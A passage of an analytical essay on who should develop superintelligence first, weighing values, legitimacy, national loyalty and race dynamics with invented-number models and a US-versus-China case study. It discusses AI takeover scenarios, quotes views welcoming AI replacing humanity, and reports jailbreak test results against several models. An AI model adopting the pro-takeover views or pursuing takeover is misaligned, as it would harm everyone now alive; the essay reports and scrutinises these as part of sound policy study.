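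This can reverse the ranking of two developers. Suppose the first has a 99% chance of giving away 0.1% of its resources and otherwise gives nothing, while the second has a 50% chance of giving away half and otherwise gives nothing. If 0.1% is enough for everyone alive to have an excellent life, people now alive should much prefer the first developer. But on a linear version of the total view, the second is about 250 times better if both would use their gifts equally well and waste the rest.

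A supporter of the total view can reply that the view already favours sharing in most ordinary cases, because $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a billionaire. While nobody knows who will win, almost everyone would also gain from a promise that the winner will share, which would act as insurance. Bostrom and colleagues say the same about power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. Sharing may also make the race safer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries that expect to be shut out might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or launch an attack, and recommends giving them major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

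But these replies are limited, because if digital minds could get far more happiness than humans out of the same resources, then on the total view, the girl in Azerbaijan would receive only what was needed to keep the peace.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies with shareholders all over the world should build advanced AI. This would spread the profits much more widely than a secret government project probably would. But the girl has no savings, so somebody would have to buy the shares for her.

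### Living under a kind master

Thinkers in the old republican tradition (not the American party) hold that freedom means not being at anyone's mercy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Philip Pettit gives the example of the American colonists. A well-meaning British government might have taxed them only a penny, but a parliament that could take one penny could also take their last, and "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". The encyclopedia's later article of the same title describes a slave who studies his master's character and learns to stay on his good side. The master interferes less and less, but it would be strange to say that the slave is becoming free.

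A developer with lasting control could be a master of this kind. It might give everyone a star system and leave them alone, but they would keep those systems only because it chose not to take them back. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, points out that a slave will probably do what the master wants without being told, in case the master steps in. Similarly, people might avoid criticising the developer, which would then control them without having to intervene.

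The republican remedy is to make the master less powerful, since a nicer master is still a master. To include this in the earlier formula, suppose that lasting control by anyone, however kind, makes the future worse by an amount *d*. The expected value of a developer finishing first is then

*a* × [*L* × (*v* − *d*) + (1 − *L*) × *s*] + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

If two developers have the same *a* and *L*, *d* cancels out and the difference between them is still *a* × *L* × (*v*₁ − *v*₂). Domination is therefore a reason to prefer a developer that would give up its power or couldn't keep it, but not a reason to prefer one would-be ruler to another. In the first set of invented numbers, the better developer's permanent rule was worth 0.5 and a shared future 0.4, so if *d* is more than 0.1, one should hope that rivals catch up even with the better developer.

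Someone who holds the total view can agree that absolute power is dangerous. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a kind ruler turns cruel or loses power to someone cruel, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%. This risk is a reason to expect a lower *v*, but it doesn't count against a developer that really would produce a future worth 0.9.

The republican and total views still disagree about a developer that hands over power to an elected world government but secretly keeps a switch that would let it take everything back. Suppose it never uses the switch and nobody ever finds out. On the republican view, everyone is unfree for as long as the switch exists, but on the total view, nothing bad has happened unless being wrong about something they care about makes people's lives worse.

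Many people will side with the total view here. Critics of republicanism have long suspected that people really want a low chance of interference, which an exceptionally kind master can provide. In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) thinks that removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. And freedom from domination can't be all that matters, because a community could regulate every detail of its members' lives by fair and well-known rules without dominating them, and hardly anyone would want to live there.

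*AI centralization and the One Ring* applies Pettit's argument to a single project that becomes far more powerful than everyone else. The essay contrasts this with legitimate ways to gain influence, such as winning people over or getting rich by selling them things they want. It accepts that other considerations, such as safety, might outweigh the illegitimacy of a single project. But it also raises the concern that power corrupts, because a ruler who doesn't need anyone no longer feels the social pressure that makes most people behave decently.

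*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that most people are basically good when they feel safe, and that a ruler with no rivals and a truthful superintelligence to consult would probably become a better person. It puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10% and describes this as low. But if the best future is worth 1 and a very bad outcome is worth −9, a 10% chance of the very bad outcome cancels out a 90% chance of the best future.

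### The right to decide

Lazar says that people who govern others have to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who have it. Facebook's Oversight Board often seems to make reasonable decisions by excellent procedures. But it has its job only because Facebook created it, so in his view it has no authority to govern. He thinks such authority has to come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures.

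He imagines a virtual society called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made forbidden acts impossible. Anyone who tries to hit or rob somebody fails. (Scott Alexander's suggestion that a ruler could make fists pass through people is similar.) Pre-Emptopolis needs no police, and its residents don't have to know the rules. They can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose those rules, but the designers also decide whether anyone can protest. Obedience there is no evidence of consent because residents can't disobey, whereas people in an ordinary country who could break the law and don't are giving it at least a little support.

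With superintelligence, even a vote might be poor evidence of consent. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A developer with one might win 99% of the vote in a referendum on its plans and still have no more right to carry them out than before. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent should perhaps count only if each person had a capable AI adviser of their own.

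If the developer's AI can best judge what to do, it is unclear why agreement should matter. Bostrom and colleagues note that political participation gives governments information and makes them consider everyone's interests, and that it may also be good in itself. A superintelligence might already have the information and be able to predict what people want. People might then come to see voting as quaint, or even perverse if it only made things worse.

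*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses several theories of democracy that bear on this. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups make better decisions than experts, which may stop being true once the expert is a superintelligence. Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) instead defends democracy on the grounds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. You can accept this without doubting the expert's judgment, just as you can know how your neighbour should spend her savings and still have no right to spend them.

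AI companies already face this criticism. Anthropic publishes the principles that it wants its AI, Claude, to follow, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that publishing them provides transparency but not legitimacy. According to the article, Anthropic left public input out of the product even though its own researchers had shown that it worked. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that inviting the public's input isn't the same as giving the public control, because whoever invites it still decides what is up for discussion. They want the public to decide first whether anyone should build such systems at all.

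### A better claim or better values

Suppose one developer has democratic authority and the other doesn't, but the other has better values. An aligned future would be worth 0.35 under the first and 0.45 under the second, and *a* is 0.9 for both. Choosing the legitimate developer lowers expected value by 0.09, which is as bad as replacing a 9% chance of the best feasible future with extinction. If we count only people now alive, a 9% risk of extinction means 720 million expected deaths. Few people would accept so large a loss for legitimacy alone.

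But voters can also correct a government that answers to them. If they have a 50% chance of raising the value of the legitimate developer's future from 0.35 to 0.6, its expected value is 0.475, which is higher than the other developer's 0.45. Good values at the start are therefore less of an advantage if nobody can fix later mistakes.

Lazar allows an exception for grave and urgent threats, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something terrible. A developer might have this excuse for taking control if it were the only one able to stop a reckless rival. But the excuse lasts only as long as the emergency. Forethought suggests that any project that might become a world government should have temporary rules that its members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as countries did with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

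Democratic authority doesn't guarantee good values either. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AI project. Partly for this reason, Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a world democracy. Replacing one ruler with 100 million voters spreads power 100 million times more widely, while then adding the rest of humanity spreads it only 80 times further.

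This is a reasonable argument about results, but it would hardly satisfy someone in an excluded country who wanted a say in their own future. Even a world democracy, though, would leave out animals, digital minds and everyone not yet born, who together may be nearly everyone the decision affects.

Sharing power also helps on the total view, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with the best values who can trade with the rest. But this benefit doesn't require a democracy. In one model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, one person in 10,000 wants the best possible future, one in 10,000 wants something incompatible with it, and the rest don't care about distant galaxies. If 10,000 people share power, they achieve about 43% of the possible value on average. Adding more people can never raise this above 50%, and it increases the chance that one of them will want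 to destroy everything.

From several models like this, the essay concludes that power is best shared among between 10,000 and a million people, if they differ from each other as much as two people chosen at random. Even with a million, only one person in 8,000 would have a share. The essay leaves out unfairness and illegitimacy, and says that including them would probably favour spreading power more widely.

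### One's own country

People might also want their own country to win simply because it is theirs. Most of us think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and people could say the same about their fellow citizens, who pay for the same hospitals and defend each other in wars. From an impartial view, this isn't a basic reason, because if being Swedish is a reason to want Sweden to win, being Norwegian is an equally good reason to want Norway to win, and the two cancel out.

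People who favor their own side usually still accept limits on loyalty. A father may rescue his own daughter from a sinking ship first, but he may not throw other children out of the lifeboat to make room for her. Loyalty is also a weaker reason to want your side to win if there is plenty for everyone. If Norway would use superintelligence to give every Swede an excellent life, Swedes would need to develop it first only for the sake of power or glory.

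Bostrom and colleagues consider only aims that would make sense for everyone to adopt. For example, if a crisis gave each of two countries a reason to harm the other, the advice for both would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which nobody wants. The aim "help your own country win" can have the same problem.

Suppose two countries are equally decent. A careful project has a 60% chance of aligning its AI, and a hurried one has 50%. If only one country hurries, it finishes first 90% of the time. If both hurry or neither does, each is equally likely to finish first. Loyal citizens value an aligned future at 1 if their own country runs it and 0.5 if the rival does. Impartial citizens value both at 0.75, and everyone values an AI takeover at 0.

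| What the countries do | Loyal citizen | Impartial citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Only own country hurries | 0.480 | 0.383 |
| Only the rival hurries | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Both hurry | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Loyal citizens do better by their own standards if their country hurries, whatever the rival does. If both sides are loyal, both hurry, and everyone gets 0.375 instead of the 0.450 they would get if both were careful. Impartial citizens do better if their country is careful, whatever the rival does, so two impartial countries would not start this race.

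Loyalty could also make it harder to cooperate after someone has won. Forethought gives the example of people who value copies of themselves at 1 per unit of resources, their own nation's glory at 0.8, and a good that everyone shares at 0.11. Ten people from ten countries each do best if they all pay for the shared good, which is worth 1.1 to each of them. But if the ten come from five countries, two from each, they would rather pair up and pay for national glory, which is worth 1.6. (Forethought has 20 people in the second case, but with these numbers the shared good would then be worth 2.2 to each, so they should still choose it.)

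An impartial person could still accept loyalty as a rule of thumb. People usually know more about their own government than about foreign ones, and they can vote against it or take it to court. If everyone monitors their own country's AI project, every project has someone watching it. This gives people a reason to make their own country's project safer and more generous, but only a weak reason to hope that it wins.

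### Beyond humanity

If it is arbitrary to favour one's own country, it may be arbitrary to favour one's own species. Bostrom (2024) takes this idea very far in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The cosmic host is his term for whatever has the most power on the largest scale, such as galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences built by others, or a god. He thinks a host of some kind probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may be living in somebody's simulation.

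The members of the host may have norms, as people do. Even if they could never meet, each might predict the others' behaviour and adjust its own. Bostrom compares humanity to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The passenger may be strong enough to shut it anyway, but probably shouldn't. If there are moral truths, the host may also be better than we are at finding them. He concludes that we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and respects their norms. Caring only about life on Earth might be selfish in the way that caring only about oneself is.

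If Bostrom is right, a developer's modesty could matter more than its kindness to humans. A kind developer that claimed every galaxy for humanity might be worse than a less kind one that took a few and left the rest. But the host wouldn't necessarily welcome an AI takeover, because human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. If AIs that escape human control tend to want everything, and to want different things from each other, the host would probably prefer us to solve alignment. But if such AIs all wanted the same thing and made up most of the host, it might prefer us to fail.

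Bostrom also suspects that the host would dislike a long delay that made superintelligence less likely ever to exist. The host would probably mind much less if the leading developer paused for six months to check its safety systems.

This resembles the argument about consent, on a larger scale, because humanity would be making an enormous decision without consulting the host. But a developer can ask other people what they want, whereas nobody knows how to ask the host. It is also unclear why the most powerful beings in the universe would deserve our obedience. If they were cruel, following their norms might be prudent but wrong. Bostrom offers several possible reasons for deference without relying on any one of them.

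Some people go further and say humanity should be willing to make way for AI. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and took over, since humans succeeded earlier species too. It also quotes a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting to a future in which the best kind of intelligence wins.

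Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about other minds too, even ones with nothing like human values. They think a superintelligence built with today's understanding would probably kill everyone and fill the galaxies with things that feel nothing. Soares imagines one that covers the universe with puppet shows so complex that no two are alike, but with no audience. So someone who hopes for many kinds of minds can't hand the universe to a mind that would wipe out all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the paradox of tolerance.

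Much of this reply depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about what the AI would do. If an AI would create a wonderful civilisation of conscious beings, someone with the total view might accept that outcome even if everyone now alive died. Yudkowsky and Soares would not, and they call killing everyone who gets in the way of your vision "supervillain behavior". But they also think that humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that it would be dystopian to hold the future to the values of 21st-century humans for ever. A human developer that used an obedient AI to seize every galaxy, and never let any other kind of mind exist, would be intolerant in just the way they fear.

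## A test case: the United States or China

The public argument about who should develop superintelligence first is mostly about the United States and China. American politicians and AI executives tend to assume that the world would be better off if the United States developed it first. In 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong who was a citizen of neither country asked why. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* compares artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) under the Chinese Communist Party and under the US government. The user asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each, and saw no obvious reason to prefer either.

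### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. A dictator with that lead could also police the country with obedient robots and never again fear a coup.

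Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and that free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. He doesn't rest his case on Americans having better values.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the groups he most fears could use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Autocrats today need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to carry out inhumane orders, and AI could remove that limit. Amodei puts democracies second and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would arm them with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

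The case for an American lead is strongest if the AI obeys whoever built it, a short lead can become decisive, and the winning democracy stays democratic. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei assumes all three. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman AI to be hard to control, and wants a long lead partly so that the United States could slow down and make its AI safer. Amodei also considers misaligned AI a real risk, and warns that democratic governments might turn AI weapons on their own people to seize power.

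The argument in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) depends less on a decisive lead. The paper describes a contest with no finish line, in which the leading countries shape the rules for everyone else. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Earlier calculations assumed that the value of a shared future, *s*, is the same whoever finishes first. If Anthropic is right, *s* is higher when a democracy leads, so who leads matters even if rivals catch up. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so its claims need checking.

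In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) doubts that a country's values spread along with its technology. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Drexel wants the United States to lead, but thinks it would have to build democratic values into its AI deliberately. The Chinese government already tries to build in its own values through regulations that require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values".

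Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, questions the timing. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He expects AI to spread slowly too. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself. This is a fair objection, because people had to electrify armies themselves, while a superintelligence could do much of the equivalent work, although it would still have to wait for somebody to build the drone factories.

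A Chinese lead might not mean Chinese conquest, either. China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, compared with over 700 for the United States, and spends half as large a share of its national income on its armed forces. Its last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. But a country that planned to dominate others once it was strong enough would have good reason to behave peacefully until then. In 1895, the United States had a tiny army and had barely ventured beyond its own continent, but within a few years it was taking colonies from Spain. China's record abroad is therefore fairly weak evidence about what it would do with superintelligence.

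### Repression now and in the far future

Many people would answer the LessWrong questioner by citing the camps where the Chinese government has held about a million Uyghurs. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney argues that we can infer less about the far future from such crimes than one might think. He takes a roughly utilitarian view and imagines trillions of people, nearly all of them culturally Han Chinese. The government might have assimilated the minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settled space. Either way, few of them would be left to persecute.

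This may be right on the total view, but a person-affecting view gives weight to what happens to people alive today, including Uyghurs. On that view, the camps are some of the best evidence available about how the party would treat people it distrusts. Delaney accepts that the picture also looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

Like Scott Alexander, Delaney thinks everyone else might gain some freedom once nobody could overthrow the government. Small drones could stop violent rebels, so the police would no longer need to control what people say. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that the party already oppresses the average citizen much less than it did under Mao, partly because better surveillance has made it safer. But Delaney isn't confident. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were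 firmly established, and free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything.

The argument also treats the party as one person. The party could be perfectly safe from the public while its leader still feared his colleagues. And a leader who was 99.9% safe might imprison thousands of people to remove the last 0.1% of the danger.

Delaney is less worried about the economy. Central planners have done worse than markets partly because they couldn't process enough information, and a superintelligence might be able to. It would probably at least avoid disasters like the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China. Delaney therefore expects the average person in a Chinese-led future to have a fairly good life. His main objection is that this future would miss most of the value it could have had.

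### Moral progress

Delaney thinks the best futures would be very different from today's world, so people will have to keep changing their minds about morality. In his view, most of the moral progress of recent centuries, in the treatment of peasants, women, minorities and animals, began in the West and then spread, though he mentions the high employment of Soviet women as a partial exception. If there are moral truths, they will probably look strange by the standards of any current ideology, and a liberal society is more likely to take strange ideas seriously than one where people must agree with Xi Jinping.

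Delaney's evidence is thin. When a reader asked for a source for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he admitted it was largely "vibes-based". Joseph Chu, another commenter, pointed out that the Mohists of ancient China held views very similar to utilitarianism long before anyone in Europe did. Delaney also mentions that Chinese people give 0.03% of national income to charity, compared with 1.44% for Americans, though he gives the comparison little weight. Chu explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. Delaney says he is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better.

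Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, replied that the West also has more of the views Delaney would like least, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment for what they do or even think. Dai also feared that Western subcultures might break away with their own AIs, settle in space and live by their own rules. Despite his family's history with the party, he was torn and might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future, though he considered both options incredibly risky. Althaus answered that Chinese respondents in his survey were somewhat more likely than Americans to want endless punishment. This undermines Dai's example, but a freer society could still produce more extreme ideas of other kinds.

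Another commenter, Elias Au-Yeung, suggested that an American-led future would be more variable, so the worst outcomes might also be more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese-led future would certainly be worth 0.05, while an American-led one has a 10% chance of being worth 0.9, an 88% chance of being worth 0.05 and a 2% chance of being a horror. The American-led future is better unless the horror is worth less than −4.2. Someone who thinks suffering counts much more than happiness could easily believe it is.

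All this assumes that free societies would keep their variety of opinions. Dai expects the AIs that run a future economy to be copies of a single system, or at least to share its values, because that would be most efficient. If he is right, an American victory might end the experiments and competition that Aschenbrenner wants to protect.

### Which country would be more careful

None of these values would matter if the AI didn't obey. Delaney thinks a Chinese lead would significantly reduce the chance of solving alignment in time, because fewer people in China understand the risk. The United States is also ahead now, so if China took the lead, its lead would probably be narrow, with both sides racing. A project can pause for three months to work on safety much more easily if it is a year ahead than if it is a month ahead. On the other hand, a Chinese lead would probably mean that the state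 had taken control of the country's AI projects, which might then stop racing one another.

Chinese companies seem to publish less about safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's rules, one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Another test, which a LessWrong commenter cites, found a much smaller difference. DeepSeek R1 failed to block 100% of the harmful prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o 86% and a model from Meta 96%.

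These tests measure whether a model will help criminals, which is different from *a*, the chance that a superintelligence will do what its developer intends. A model that did whatever anyone asked might be easy for its developer to control. Still, a company that makes little effort to prevent misuse may also make little effort to ensure that its models do what it intends.

Commenters on LessWrong also compared the people working on AI risk in the two countries. One asked where to find China's equivalents of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or of the researchers who have resigned from OpenAI over safety. Another cited a 2024 Concordia AI report showing that Chinese experts discuss the risk, sometimes including extinction, though much less prominently than Americans. Chu mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had met a member of the Politburo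 who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously. Hinton thought China was more likely than the United States to do something about it.

The party may have a selfish reason to be careful. Autocrats fear rivals, and a superintelligence could be the most dangerous one they ever faced. The party has also shown that it will put other goals ahead of speed. In 2026, it was still turning away Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States had agreed to let China buy them, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. But a government that slows AI down to protect chipmakers and jobs may still be bad at recognising a dangerous system.

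China's Communist Party may be readier than an American government to stop a dangerous AI, but slower to find out that it has one, perhaps too slow to act in time. An American engineer who notices something alarming can tell a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would have to tell the party privately and hope that the right official wanted to know. People who report bad news to autocratic governments also often get blamed for it. One LessWrong commenter thought China would be less open about warning signs and reckless decisions, citing its suppression of information about the origins of COVID.

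The party's wish for control would lead it to shut down a disobedient AI, but also to use an obedient one to stay in power forever. So if that wish made *a* higher for China, it would probably make *v* lower.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and he warns that tighter controls on chip exports would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Anthropic believes that a large American lead would make such cooperation more likely, because the United States could negotiate from strength. Delaney can't tell whether a large lead would make war more or less likely. A country that was far behind might accept that it couldn't win, or it might attack out of desperation.

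### Who would share the benefits

Chu thinks a Chinese superintelligence might be better for ordinary people, because China's ruling party is still communist in name and could spread the wealth fairly equally. He fears that in the West, the owners of AI companies might own everything, while everyone else lives on a basic income the owners could withdraw. He admits that party leaders might also keep the benefits for themselves.

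The party's record is mixed. One LessWrong commenter credits Xi with campaigns against inequality and corruption, but says he opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous state benefits for people he considers lazy. During economic slumps, his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving consumers money. Delaney worries that the party would care less about its people once it no longer needed their work. Voters could demand their share of the benefits even if nobody needed their work, but only if elections still decided who held power.

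Foreigners can't vote in either country. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Chinese leaders might see their values as right for China, whereas Americans tend to think democracy is right for everyone. If so, a Chinese winner might leave Nigeria alone, while an American one might try to improve its government. Nigerians would disagree about which they prefer. On the total view, how the winner treats foreigners on Earth hardly matters compared with who gets the rest of the universe, and a country that left them all alone could still take every other galaxy.

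### Culture, government and leaders

"America" can mean the American people, their constitution or whoever is president, and one can trust any of these without trusting the others. The same is true of China, the Chinese Communist Party and Xi Jinping.

Culture is probably the weakest reason to prefer either country. Delaney notes that Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, so he blames the difference on the mainland's system of government. Another commenter quoted happiness scores of 6.669 out of 10 for Taiwan and 5.921 for China, though Taiwan is also much richer.

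A reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cited Christian Welzel's 2011 study of values in 87 countries. The study found that people in Japan supported personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression more strongly than people in the United States or Britain. The difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once Welzel accounted for education, access to information and scientific output.

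People within a country also differ widely. One commenter argued that 100 random Americans writing principles for an AI would value self-determination more than 100 random Chinese people would. Another replied that nobody would choose the people at random, and that even Google's staff are unlike Americans in general.

The systems of government differ much more clearly. The United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, which can expose and correct a government's mistakes. But these checks work because presidents and companies need other people's cooperation, which a superintelligence could make unnecessary. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that whoever controlled one would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country too. Amodei worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's help, and says safeguards in some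 democracies are already eroding.

When Kevin Xia, a commenter, asked whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy once it had AGI, Delaney agreed that this was a real concern but replied that it is better to risk losing democracy than not to have it in the first place. That is true if an American autocrat would be no worse than a Chinese one.

If a few people end up with all the power, their own characters could matter more than their country's traditions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought the most important thing might be how leaders prefer to work out what to do, including whether they would use new technology to become wiser. Delaney thought good advice might be enough, but acknowledged that leaders might have to be wise themselves. Cotton-Barratt's concern seems justified, since an unwise leader could choose AI advisers that agreed with everything they said.

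Several LessWrong commenters expected governments to take over the leading AI projects, as the American government would surely have done if a private company had been about to build the first nuclear bomb. If superintelligence arrives before January 2029, the choice might then be between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. A few years later, it could be between two people few have heard of. The commenter titotal objected that Delaney treats the party's present values as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century. Delaney answered that a superintelligence could freeze those values in place. When superintelligence arrives could therefore matter a great deal, because it would decide which leader's values became permanent.

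### What each conclusion depends on

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the case for America depends on its democracy surviving. Suppose the first country to develop superintelligence gains lasting control. A future under a working democracy is worth 0.4, one under any autocrat is worth 0.1, and an AI takeover is worth 0. If both countries are equally likely to align their AI, it is better for America to win as long as its democracy has any chance of surviving. It is better for China to win only if China is sufficiently more likely to align its AI.

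| Chance that American democracy survives | Average value of American control | How many times higher China's *a* must be |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 1 |

Someone who thinks a party protective of its power would be twice as likely to keep its AI under control should therefore still prefer an American victory if democracy has a 50% chance of surviving, but not if it has a 10% chance. If an American autocrat would be worse than a Chinese one, with a future worth 0 instead of 0.1, an American victory is better only if democracy has more than a 25% chance of surviving, even when both countries are equally careful.

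If rivals usually catch up, safety matters much more than the leader's system of government. Suppose the chance of lasting control is only 5%, a shared future is worth 0.4 whoever leads, and American democracy has an even chance of surviving. A Chinese lead is then better if China's *a* is just 2% higher than America's in relative terms. The threshold would be higher if, as Anthropic claims, the leader sets the rules. For example, if a shared future were worth 0.4 after an American lead and 0.3 after a Chinese one, China's *a* would have to be about 35% higher for a Chinese lead to be better.

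Delaney's argument from moral progress also assumes that a comfortable future can still miss nearly all possible value. On a bounded view of value, the pleasant but stagnant future he expects from China might be worth 0.9 and a freer one 0.95. With lasting control, China would need an *a* only about 6% higher to make up the difference. People who hold a bounded view should therefore care mostly about which country is more careful, and the current evidence on safety, though thin, favours the United States.

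## How much risk a better developer is worth

Suppose two companies are about equally close to superintelligence, and the one with better intentions could probably win by cutting its safety testing short. Its leaders might justify this by saying that their testing is useless if a worse company launches first. Critics might object that the company's good intentions won't help anyone if its AI doesn't obey.

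The earlier formula can weigh these dangers against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the better developer finishes first, and let *wg* and *wb* be the average values of an aligned future if the better or the worse developer does. A 1 marks what happens if the better developer races, and a 0 what happens if it doesn't. If an AI takeover is worth 0, and *a* is the same whoever wins, racing is worthwhile only if

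*a*₁ × [*p*₁ × *wg* + (1 − *p*₁) × *wb*] > *a*₀ × [*p*₀ × *wg* + (1 − *p*₀) × *wb*].

Each bracket is the average value of an aligned future. Racing raises this average because it makes the better developer more likely to win, but it lowers *a* because it leaves less time for safety.

Suppose *wg* is 0.45, as before, and racing raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9. If *wb* is 0.25, the average value of an aligned future is 0.35 without racing and 0.43 with it. Racing is then worthwhile only if it reduces *a* by less than about 19%, for example from 0.6 to no lower than 0.49. If the rival is almost as good, with a *wb* of 0.4, the limit on that reduction is about 4.5%. If the rival is malicious, with a *wb* of −0.45, an aligned future has an average value of zero without racing, so racing is worthwhile if it leaves any chance of alignment.

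If the value of an AI takeover, *u*, is not 0, one has to subtract *u* from both brackets. The table gives the largest fall in *a* worth accepting.

| Rival's *wb* | *u* = 0.1 | *u* = 0 | *u* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 19% | 8.6% |
| −0.45 | any fall | any fall that leaves *a* above zero | 42% |

Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be worse than extinction, perhaps because the AI would make people suffer, should therefore accept much less risk of one to beat any of these rivals. Someone who thinks a takeover would be mildly good should prefer a guaranteed takeover to a 50% chance that the malicious developer wins.

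The limits also depend on how much racing achieves. If the rival speeds up in response and *p* rises only to 0.6, the limit against a rival with a *wb* of 0.25 falls from 19% to about 5%. If *p* doesn't rise at all, no loss of safety is worth accepting. If rivals usually catch up, so that *L* is only 0.05, *wg* and *wb* are nearly equal (0.405 and 0.385 with the first set of invented numbers), and the limit is about 2% even if *p* rises to 0.9.

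### What happens when everyone races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams that all reason in this way. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

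In the racing test's terms, a team's enmity, *e*, is 1 − *wb*/*wg*, using the team's own estimates of both values. A team that expects a future worth 0.45 if it wins and 0.25 if its rival wins has an enmity of 0.44. The malicious rival would give an enmity of 2, but the paper leaves out cases above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed.

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But there was already a 1/*n* chance that the team would win, and in that case it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

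*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
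| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

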